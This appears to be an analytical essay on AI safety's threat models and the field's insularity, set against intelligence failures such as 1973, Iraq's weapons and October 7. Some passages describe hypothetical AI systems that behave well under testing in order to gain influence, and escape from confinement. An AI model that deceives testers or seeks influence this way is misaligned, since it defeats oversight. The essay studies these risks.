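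People who accept the takeover model have good reason to test AI systems for deception and hacking skills, and to track how much AI research AI is doing. They have less reason to follow wages, electricity prices or elections, which matter to them mostly because they affect when a dangerous system arrives and who is in charge when it does. A county's ban on data centers, for example, looks to them like a small delay, and the anger behind it is easy to ignore.

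The threat model also affects how researchers read the behavior of AI systems. Catching a system lying is evidence of danger, but a system that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have worked out that behaving well is the best way to gain influence. Someone who accepts the second possibility will find good behavior only slightly reassuring, so the evidence tends to raise their estimate of the danger. An analyst who interpreted every troop movement as part of an exercise was in a similar position.

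The resemblance is only partial, because the reasoning is sound if the system can tell when people are testing it. An intelligence officer would not take an enemy's peaceful statements at face value either. The important question is whether some other observation could show that the system is safe. Interpretability researchers are looking for one inside the models, where a system should have more trouble deceiving them. Their work could serve the purpose Zeira intended for his listening devices, as long as the researchers decide in advance what a reassuring result would look like and check often enough.

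### Harm without a takeover

People in and near the field have proposed several other threat models. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made an early case for one in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a machine malfunctions or a person abuses it. The conditions that made that step likely may have built up over years, and they called the risk from such conditions structural risk. For example, better sensors and data analysis might help one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons. Both would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every AI system worked perfectly and nobody intended harm.

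Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in the same year. He thought the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise was probably wrong, and he described two other routes to disaster. The slower one arises because machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than prevent crime, and raise reported satisfaction more easily than help someone live well. As institutions hand more decisions to machine learning systems, they get better at hitting such targets, while people lose the ability to steer institutions toward what people want.

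The faster route involves systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, which is also a good strategy for gaining influence, so training may select for such systems without anyone noticing. They would be useful and cooperative until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover from many of them failing at once.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose survey with Gyevnar objected to equating AI safety with preventing extinction, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes an accumulative risk as one in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event brings on a catastrophe. An observer who studied only the final event would conclude that it happened without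 warning.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and describe a threat that needs no critical event. People have influence over economies and governments partly because those institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people may lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could cause a permanent loss of human control this way, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile system. The early signs would be in labor markets and tax receipts, which nobody can measure by testing a model.

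These accounts lead people to look at more of the world, but some are just as hard to disprove as the takeover model. Christiano writes that in the slow scenario people really would get richer for a while, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. Prosperity is therefore not evidence against the scenario. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, the gradual accounts also share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A financial crash or a political revolt could interrupt it, and an analyst who was sure of gradual disempowerment might miss those too.

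### Critch's blind spot and the replies

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch offered an explanation for why such ideas had trouble catching on. AI safety has drawn many of its people from two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who gather online to discuss how to reason well. Critch argued that both had become biased against thinking about power, especially situations in which many AI systems serve many people with conflicting interests. He found it harder to interest rationalists in this subject than to interest AI researchers with no ties to either group.

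Some of the neglect had been deliberate. Critch recalled that influential rationalists avoided discussing who would control advanced AI because they feared encouraging governments and companies to compete for it. By 2021 the competition was happening anyway, but the habit remained. Some of the neglect was a defensive reflex, which Critch admitted he had shared. When he raised the danger of extinction as a graduate student, people would reply, "Whose values would a safe AI serve?", and he came to regard the question as a way to change the subject. Critch also suspected that readers who distrusted their own judgment had taken a much-cited rationalist essay on how politics ruins people's thinking as advice to ignore politics, though it gave no such advice.

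Christiano disagreed. He estimated that fewer than 2% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020 were about situations with several AI systems, compared with perhaps 10 to 20% of the work in Critch's two communities. He agreed that these communities spent less time on shifting the balance of power, but he did so deliberately, because he preferred to work on outcomes nearly everyone would want, such as avoiding a disaster in which nobody got their way. Critch answered that ordinary AI researchers were the wrong comparison because the future would depend on the people best at gaining and using power. He thought his own community understood power less well than those people did.

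Other readers had simpler explanations. One pointed out that problems with many parties are harder, so fewer people work on them in any field. Another agreed that somebody should study how AI would be used in a competitive world, but said he had nothing intelligent to contribute and would stick to alignment. Such specialization does no harm if someone else does the other work.

Critch and Christiano both relied mostly on personal impressions. Critch had no measure of how much attention should go to power, and Christiano's percentages were rough guesses. But Christiano's reply is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, because people who had never considered the alternative could not have explained why they rejected it.

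### Whether the new accounts changed the work

Insiders proposed these alternatives, but the Israeli case suggests that an organization can hold to its view even when insiders disagree. Keniezer and the intelligence chiefs of the navy and the northern command were all insiders who thought an attack was coming, and the estimate stayed the same. The commission's treatment of Shalev offers a better test, which is to compare what people say they are open to with what their organizations produce.

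The field does well on discussion. Dozens of later posts on its main forums link to *What failure looks like*, including surveys of threat models and proposals for governance research. Organizations have also changed what they do. In 2020 Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, and others published a research agenda on cooperation among AI systems and the people they serve. Critch welcomed it as a sign that the blind spot was clearing up, and a foundation to fund such work followed in 2021. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began offering grants in 2024 for research on risks that arise when AI spreads through society.

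Technical researchers' output has changed much less, and Silva and Oduro found few papers on governance or strategy. The companies' safety frameworks are stronger evidence because they commit companies to act. Hardly any of their thresholds concern gradual harm. A company could follow its framework fully while its products made a government dependent on machines that no official understood.

One reason is that a new threat model does not always call for new work. Christiano presented his two scenarios as what would happen if researchers failed to solve alignment, so a reader he fully persuaded might still continue with technical alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues instead ask for data on how much influence people have, along with international coordination, regulation and major changes to institutions. Few alignment researchers are trained for any of that. A threshold for gradual disempowerment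 is also hard to write, since nobody knows what share of wages or decisions has to pass to machines before a society is in trouble.

The criticism that the field has a fixed threat model is wrong about its debates but more accurate about its papers and safety frameworks. The takeover model also differs from the Concept, which was already obsolete by October 1973 because Sadat had abandoned the plan it described. Nothing has yet shown the takeover model to be obsolete, and it may turn out to be right. Even so, an organization that acts only on that model would be late to notice harm that came about some other way.

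### A rival model and the speed of AI progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the takeover model and set out an alternative in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions decide what becomes of AI, and that they do so slowly. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

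They separate three steps that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people change their habits and organizations to use them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

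Narayanan and Kapoor's model is in many ways better than the takeover account for noticing outside developments, because it directs attention to customers, regulators, courts and working habits. But it also encourages analysts to discount leaps in AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does good and harm mostly when people put it to use, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to its impact. An analyst who accepts this can treat every leap in ability as progress in methods and leave their assessment unchanged.

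AI has become much more capable since then. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described its effect on real-world software engineering as apparently modest. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. Elsewhere he has written that many companies have basically reached the point where AI writes all their code, but that they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He takes this as support for the slow-diffusion view and predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs would not cause a sudden break.

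He may be right, and the programmers are a good example. But the list of things AI could do without counting against the theory has grown long, much as the threshold for the Shah's crackdown kept rising. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recognize the general problem that opposing worldviews can each "seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". They also object to people who changed their minds about AI because a single product disappointed them. That is reasonable advice about one product, but someone who applies it to every new product will never change their mind, like the analyst who stayed at 5%.

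Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those predictions could fail well before anything terrible happened. Narayanan also says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks human control could fail if that process ran with no people involved, and he would rather regulate that than limit computing power.

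Believers in the takeover model also watch this development more closely than any other. So the two camps agree on one of the most important indicators but disagree about how likely it is and how much warning it would give. If Williams's three beliefs are right, someone who waits for the loop to close before changing threat models will have very little time left.

### Gloor's missed forecasts

In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor, who works on AI risk, describes his own errors. During the Covid pandemic, he expected countries with lockdowns to do much better than countries without them. This implied that, without a lockdown, restaurants would stay as busy as ever even when everybody knew someone who was sick. The difference between the countries was smaller than he forecast, because people who read about full hospitals and knew someone who was sick stayed at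 home without orders.

He had also followed AI's growing abilities but did not expect a reaction like the one to ChatGPT, which let people who had paid no attention to AI see for themselves what it could do. The change in public opinion made it much easier to ask governments for action, and many people in his circle were not ready to take advantage of it. A third miss was in the old debate about whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer. Companies connected their models to the internet and sold access, so much of that debate may have been irrelevant.

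Gloor calls such forecasts "incongruent". The forecaster gets a narrow quantity roughly right, such as infections or AI capabilities, but assumes the rest of the world stays the same, even though growth in that quantity would change how people behave. The revolt against data centers is a good example. A forecast was incongruent if it predicted an enormous building program but assumed that neighbors would not mind. Gloor suggests writing out scenarios in detail, because it is harder to overlook people's reactions when writing a story than when projecting a growth rate.

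He concedes that some of this may be hindsight, and his three examples cannot show how common such mistakes are because he chose them from his own. Not everyone had missed the commercial release of AI. Kaj Sotala replied that he and Roman Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentives to deploy increasingly capable systems, and that he had later published a diagram in which escape was only one of several ways for an AI to get out. A fan of Sotala's work responded that the diagram was in chapter 22 of a book. The fan had bought the book when it came out and read a good part of it, but had never seen that chapter.

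## Shared assumptions and weak links to other fields

Several intelligence agencies can agree and still be wrong. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission criticized Israel for letting a single agency evaluate intelligence for the government, and an obvious remedy is to consult several. The United States had more than a dozen in October 2002, when they issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and probably chemical ones, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. American forces invaded five months later. Searchers found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear program after 1991.

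President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong, and it concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about these weapons (WMD Commission, 2005). Having many agencies had not helped much, because they started from the same assumption and relied on the same source about biological weapons.

### One source behind a hundred reports

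The agencies believed that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants to hide them from inspectors. Nearly all the information about these plants came from one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, Curveball provided about 100 reports on the plants, and three other people provided one each. The CIA had already judged one of those three to be a fabricator. Readers of the estimate learned only that the information came from "multiple" sources.

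Officials grew more certain of the story although they had little new evidence. In December 2000, analysts wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. By October 2001, they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

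Nobody had properly checked the credibility of Curveball, an Iraqi defector who said Iraq was making biological weapons in trailers. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and let the Americans meet him only once. The Defense Department officials who passed on his reports thought it was the analysts' job to decide whether he was credible. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible, and it seemed plausible to them partly because it fitted what they already believed. When images of one site showed a wall blocking the path the trailers supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

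This suspicion dated from 1991, when the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than any of them had thought. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq of hiding weapons again, but objected that analysts had come to want proof that Iraq had none. A shared assumption can produce a false alarm as easily as a missed warning. The Americans explained away signs that Iraq had no weapons, much as Israeli officers had explained away signs of danger in 1973.

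Even people with doubts about Curveball assumed that somebody else had better evidence. In autumn 2002, a CIA division chief heard from the foreign service that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other reporting supported the estimate. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had illegal weapons, which seemed reassuring, but some of them had read Curveball's reports too.

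The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's mandate covered only the intelligence agencies, which left open whether White House pressure had caused the problem. If it had, that pressure would have been another influence the agencies shared.

### How much fifty opinions are worth

A standard formula shows how much weight to give a group's agreement when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n analysts each estimate a quantity, such as the year an event will happen, and their errors are typically the same size. The correlation between any two analysts' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

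If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error (a measure of its typical size, squared) by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging cancels only the part that is peculiar to each analyst, and the variance shrinks by a smaller factor:

effective number of independent judgments = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 analysts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 divided by 15.7, or about 3. The table gives the result for other values.

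| Analysts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1 |

When analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 analysts to 500 adds almost no accuracy, because the group can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent analysts. Four analysts with unrelated errors would do better than the 500. Curveball's hundred reports belong in the last column of the table because they all came from one person.

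The correlation ρ is between members' errors, not their opinions. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, but that isn't a sign of a problem, because they are right and the evidence comes from many separate studies. Estimating ρ for a group requires comparing many of its past judgments with what happened, or at least tracing where its members got their views.

### What the FBI and the CIA did not tell each other

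People who share too little information can fail just as badly. Before September 11, 2001, the FBI and the CIA each had information about the coming attacks that the other needed. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reconstructed how they failed to combine it.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al Qaeda and later one of the September 11 hijackers, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him in Bangkok. The agency knew that he had an American visa. In March, a cable reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi, another future hijacker who had traveled with him, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none of them acted on it.

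On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating al Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole*. The analyst showed them three photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why anyone had been following the people in them. The analyst didn't know. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with a man who helped direct the *Cole* bombing. Nobody asked the CIA analyst, who volunteered nothing. The CIA analyst later said that CIA analysts were not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed that anyone who knew the answers would speak up. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

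In late August an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA finally put together the information in the cables, and the search for Mihdhar began. The FBI assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The request was marked "routine", which allowed 30 days to respond.

Other parts of the FBI also had clues. In July, an agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but no manager at headquarters saw it before the attacks. In August, the Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who barely knew how to fly but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Tenet heard about Moussaoui on August 23, but he considered the matter an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

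The 9/11 Commission traced much of this to how the agencies had divided up the work. Those that dealt with foreign threats watched for attacks overseas, while the domestic agencies waited for evidence of al Qaeda cells already inside the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would come to the United States to attack it. The Commission compared the agencies to specialists in a hospital that has no attending physician.

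It also thought that "information sharing" was too narrow a name for the problem. A passage reprinted in *How to do it?* distinguishes cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help, from joint action, in which the agencies define the problem together from the start and may define it differently.

Better communication might not have stopped the attacks. The commission doubted that acting on the Phoenix memo would have exposed the plot, and it thought that finding Mihdhar and Hazmi in time would have taken luck as well as skill. Agencies that share evidence are less likely to repeat the mistakes of 2001, but if they also share conclusions, they may repeat the mistake of 2002 and all believe an unreliable source like Curveball.

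### A small community with one large funder

Insularity is the degree to which a group takes its information, colleagues, funding and criticism from within itself. Members of an insular field may make correlated errors, and they may never meet the people who know what they are missing.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often have close friends and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Many safety groups depend on donors connected to effective altruism. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Transformer therefore had little to gain from the criticism, though it also belongs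 to the network it describes.

People also move between AI safety groups, AI companies, funders and government. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's staff includes people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Because of these ties, agreement between METR, a government center and a company's safety team may be closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

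A shared funder can influence which subjects attract people, even if it doesn't force anyone to agree. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for interpretability is misguided and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. University researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who research interpretability, attributed its popularity partly to students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

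In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community as sociologists might study a laboratory. They looked at four activities that they argue reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company, and spend evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, and the community kept going after one of its large donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022.

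This account makes correlated errors plausible but doesn't measure them. Any profession recruits students and gives them things to read, so a similar account would fit medicine. Forecasting is also on the list, which matters more for noticing outside developments. If researchers get their expectations about the economy and politics from forecasts made within the community, they are less likely to find out that economists or pollsters expect something else.

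A critic who shares the field's main worries has made a similar complaint about its politics. The critic argues that researchers in the Bay Area hardly ever meet conservatives who care about the rule of law, or classical liberals, who distrust concentrated power. These people should be natural allies against an AI that nobody can overrule, and some of them work in the courts, agencies and legislatures that will decide what happens. A few years ago, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, discussed moving its headquarters, and the choice came down to Berkeley or Bellingham, a small city in Washington State. In about 160 comments, people considered walks, mosquitoes and ticks, but almost nobody asked whom they would no longer meet.

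The critic offers no figures, admits not having fully reviewed the field's outreach to conservatives, and says there are exceptions. The critic also leaves out the policy staff who work in Washington, D.C. Still, an organization whose employees know few conservatives will have trouble noticing when conservatives' mood changes, and Republicans have held the White House since January 2025.

### What 17 insiders said

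People in AI safety often call their own field insular. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 experts and asked, among other things, what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them regretted its poor relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought its many programmers and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 17, said that researchers treat human values as a fixed list, while social scientists see them as a product of how people interact. Four experts thought people in the field did not think for themselves enough, and three said the field had underestimated what public support and legislation could achieve.

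The interviews also contain evidence against a high correlation, because the experts disagreed on several questions. Several complained that some advocates' views were too extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Three said campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one favored a pause. Nine thought the community had relied too much on theoretical arguments, but Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work because no capable models had existed to experiment on.

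However, they mostly disagreed about strategy and research methods. People can argue fiercely about whether to pause AI and all still assume that voters will not care about data centers.

The sample was also small and not random, and asking about mistakes invites criticism. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* noted that the counts don't show what the other experts thought about each point. Another, responding to *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, thought the 17 experts were unusually close to Open Philanthropy, which would mean that even the criticism of insularity came from people near the center of the network.

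### Who writes papers with whom

The best measurements concern the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They then labeled the authors by the keywords in their papers and built a network of co-authors. The network had 4,564 people after they excluded anyone with only one paper.

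Of the ties in this network, 83.1% joined two people on the same side. If people had chosen their co-authors regardless of side, the figure would have been about half. The ethics researchers were nearly as insular as the safety researchers: 68.2% of their ties were with each other, compared with 73.5% for safety. (Both figures are below 83.1% because a tie between the sides counts against each side's own figure but only once in the total.)

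The real divide is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. Just over half of the authors had keywords from both sides in their papers. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, so the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one side. Writing a paper together also pushes two people toward the same label, so the method itself produces some of the similarity.

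Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of those chains, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is extremely fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' community labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many colleagues. Better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

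Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, since people can read work by others they never write with. The study covers only computing conferences, so it doesn't measure links to economics or international relations. Safety researchers attend some of the same conferences as ethics researchers and study the same products, so it would be surprising if they had closer ties to people who study electricity markets or Chinese politics. However, nobody seems to have measured those ties.

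In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those who studied governance or the social effects of AI. They recruited participants mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, whose attendees are probably more open to other fields than most researchers, so the survey may understate how isolated technical researchers are.

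Attitudes were only part of what kept people from doing research with human participants. When Bo and colleagues asked about the obstacles, lack of time ranked first and lack of money second. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another dropped a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Several junior researchers had advisers who discouraged such work or saw no value in it.

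Outsiders may also rarely check the field's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie coded all ten alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations, but authors can only list the limitations they have noticed.

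### Why people in the field value close ties

Close ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring, told Transformer that a known applicant is much easier to deal with than a stranger who needs vetting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Overworked peer reviewers have also been handing papers to ChatGPT. Authors can get detailed criticism quickly on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers post their work.

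The field's isolation was only partly its own choice. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the field's concerns "very fringe". A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* compares the community's attitude to a response to trauma, after the scientific establishment had ignored it for 20 years. People who could not get a hearing at conferences had good reason to start their own forums.

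Close ties also protect against what happened in New York in June 2001. Two AI safety researchers who hold related pieces of information probably know each other and would share them. That should help most with news about models, such as a new ability or a worrying test result, because somebody in the network usually has it. It does little when nobody in the network has the news, as might happen with a zoning fight.

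For the same reason, a field could keep its close ties and still gain a lot from a few outsiders. The 50 analysts with a correlation of 0.3 count for 3.2 independent judges, and hiring more colleagues like them could never raise that above about 3.3. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 4.2 if they gave that opinion about a quarter of the weight. Even an outsider whose typical error was twice as large would add 0.25, more than all the extra colleagues together. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety researchers, but the outsider's advantage grows as the correlation rises.

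Outside experts also need a say in which questions get asked. An AI safety group forecasting computing power might ask an energy economist how soon a new data center could get electricity. That would be cooperation in the 9/11 Commission's sense, and the group would probably get a good answer. But it might never learn whether local residents would let the data center be built, because it had not thought to ask.

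## Warnings received but not acted on

On the morning of October 7, 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages. Israeli military intelligence had obtained the plan for the attack more than a year earlier, and some of its own analysts had warned in writing that Hamas was rehearsing it. Better contact with outsiders would therefore not have prevented the attack.

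People can receive a warning, understand it and still do nothing. Often the person who gives it is too junior or too far outside the group to be heard. Acting on it may cost money or end friendships, and leaders can nearly always justify waiting for more definite evidence. The AI safety community seems to have had this problem before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

### The plan called Jericho Wall

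*Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a 40-page Hamas plan that the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall. Hamas planned to fire rockets, knock out the border cameras with drones, and send gunmen through 60 gaps in the fence. It followed the plan closely on October 7.

In July 2022, the intelligence officer of Israel's Gaza Division, which guarded the border, briefed senior commanders on "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and called it the gravest threat they faced, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). Most of the commanders thought Hamas could not carry it out. All armies write plans they never use, and this one went far beyond the worst surprise attack that Israel's Southern Command had prepared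 for, in which several dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points.

On July 6, 2023, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israel, told colleagues that dozens of Hamas commandos had practiced seizing a kibbutz and a military training base while senior commanders watched. The commandos had used the Quran verse that opens Hamas's attack plan. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "In short, let's wait patiently." The analyst reminded her colleagues that the 1973 attack had seemed imaginary too.

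She argued in her emails that Hamas was becoming able to carry out the plan. Her warning was limited, because she did not say that war was close or dispute the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want one. But Hamas's growing ability was reason enough to put more troops on the border, whatever Sinwar intended.

The border observers, mostly young female conscripts who watched the camera feeds, had even less standing. In the weeks before the attack, they saw Hamas's elite troops drilling almost daily. They reported mock attacks on replicas of kibbutzim and a tank, and people with maps studying the fence for weak spots. "We were just the eyes," one of them said in a BBC report that the Namibian reprinted as *They were Israel’s ‘eyes on the border’*. Hamas killed 15 observers and kidnapped seven. Some survivors believe officers ignored them because they were women. *The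 female soldiers who predicted Oct. 7* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) reports that the army declined to comment on that claim or to say why it did not heed the warnings.

Rank and sex explain only part of this, since the Gaza Division's own intelligence officer had no more success in 2022. Information about the plan also failed to reach some of the officers who needed it. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, has said he first heard of the plan after the war began, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. Some officers who reviewed it never learned that Israel had found an earlier version in 2018, so they did not know how long Hamas had been working on it. A former head of Unit 8200 said that even its commander did not know of the plan, although the unit had acquired it.

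Taking the plan seriously would also have required diverting resources from threats that seemed more pressing. Commanders worried more about the estimated 15,000 rockets in Gaza, and the government worried more about Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. In 2021, officials cut Unit 8200's coverage of Gaza and stopped it altogether at night and on weekends, and the October 7 attack came on a Saturday.

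Hanauer and Connell, who studied the case for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research center, mainly blame leaders who would not see the connections analysts had made for them. An expert panel led by retired Israeli general Sami Turgeman reached a similar view. Lappin (2025) reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that the panel found the surprise did not come from a lack of information. Roni Numa, another retired general, is reviewing how the army handled the plan. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," he said, as quoted in Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026).

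Israeli army personnel may still be afraid to raise warnings, even after the October 7 attack. Soldiers, observers and security officials said so to the October Council, a group of survivors and bereaved families, according to *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026).

### Waiting until the evidence is clear

A source in Gaza warned Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur. The source's managers considered the report unimportant because they expected more intelligence if an attack was really near. About six hours before the attack, dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done this in earlier exercises, so the officials who discussed it overnight assumed this was another one and agreed to return to the matter later.

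*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that military planners often make the mistake of expecting unambiguous warning. Copple once watched a group of American officers try to define the term for a plan. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. In theory, warnings get clearer as a war approaches, from broad signs of hostility to military preparations and finally to evidence that leaves no doubt. But Copple points out that someone always has to judge how clear the evidence is, and that an enemy will try to confuse that judgment.

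American and British intelligence agencies predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead. Russian troops massed at the border and, days before the attack, set up field hospitals. France and Germany were still caught off guard because their governments did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious, and clearer evidence would not necessarily have persuaded them.

Copple recommends plans that begin while the evidence is still ambiguous. A simple calculation shows when that makes sense. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the attack comes, and r the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. It is worth taking when the probability of attack, p, is high enough:

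p > C / (r × L)

Suppose sending a few more companies of soldiers to the border takes 1 unit of resources and would halve a loss of 100 units from an attack. They are worth sending if the chance of attack is above 2%. Calling up the reserves might take 20 units and also halve the loss, so it would be worth doing only if the chance were above 40%. Evidence too weak to justify calling up the reserves can therefore justify a less demanding precaution. In July 2023, the colonel did not have to believe the whole scenario to ask Unit 8200 to resume its weekend shifts.

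### What effective altruists heard about Sam Bankman-Fried

In 2022, some AI safety organizations lost a major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom people in their own community had warned about. Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was an effective altruist who had gone into finance to give his earnings away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

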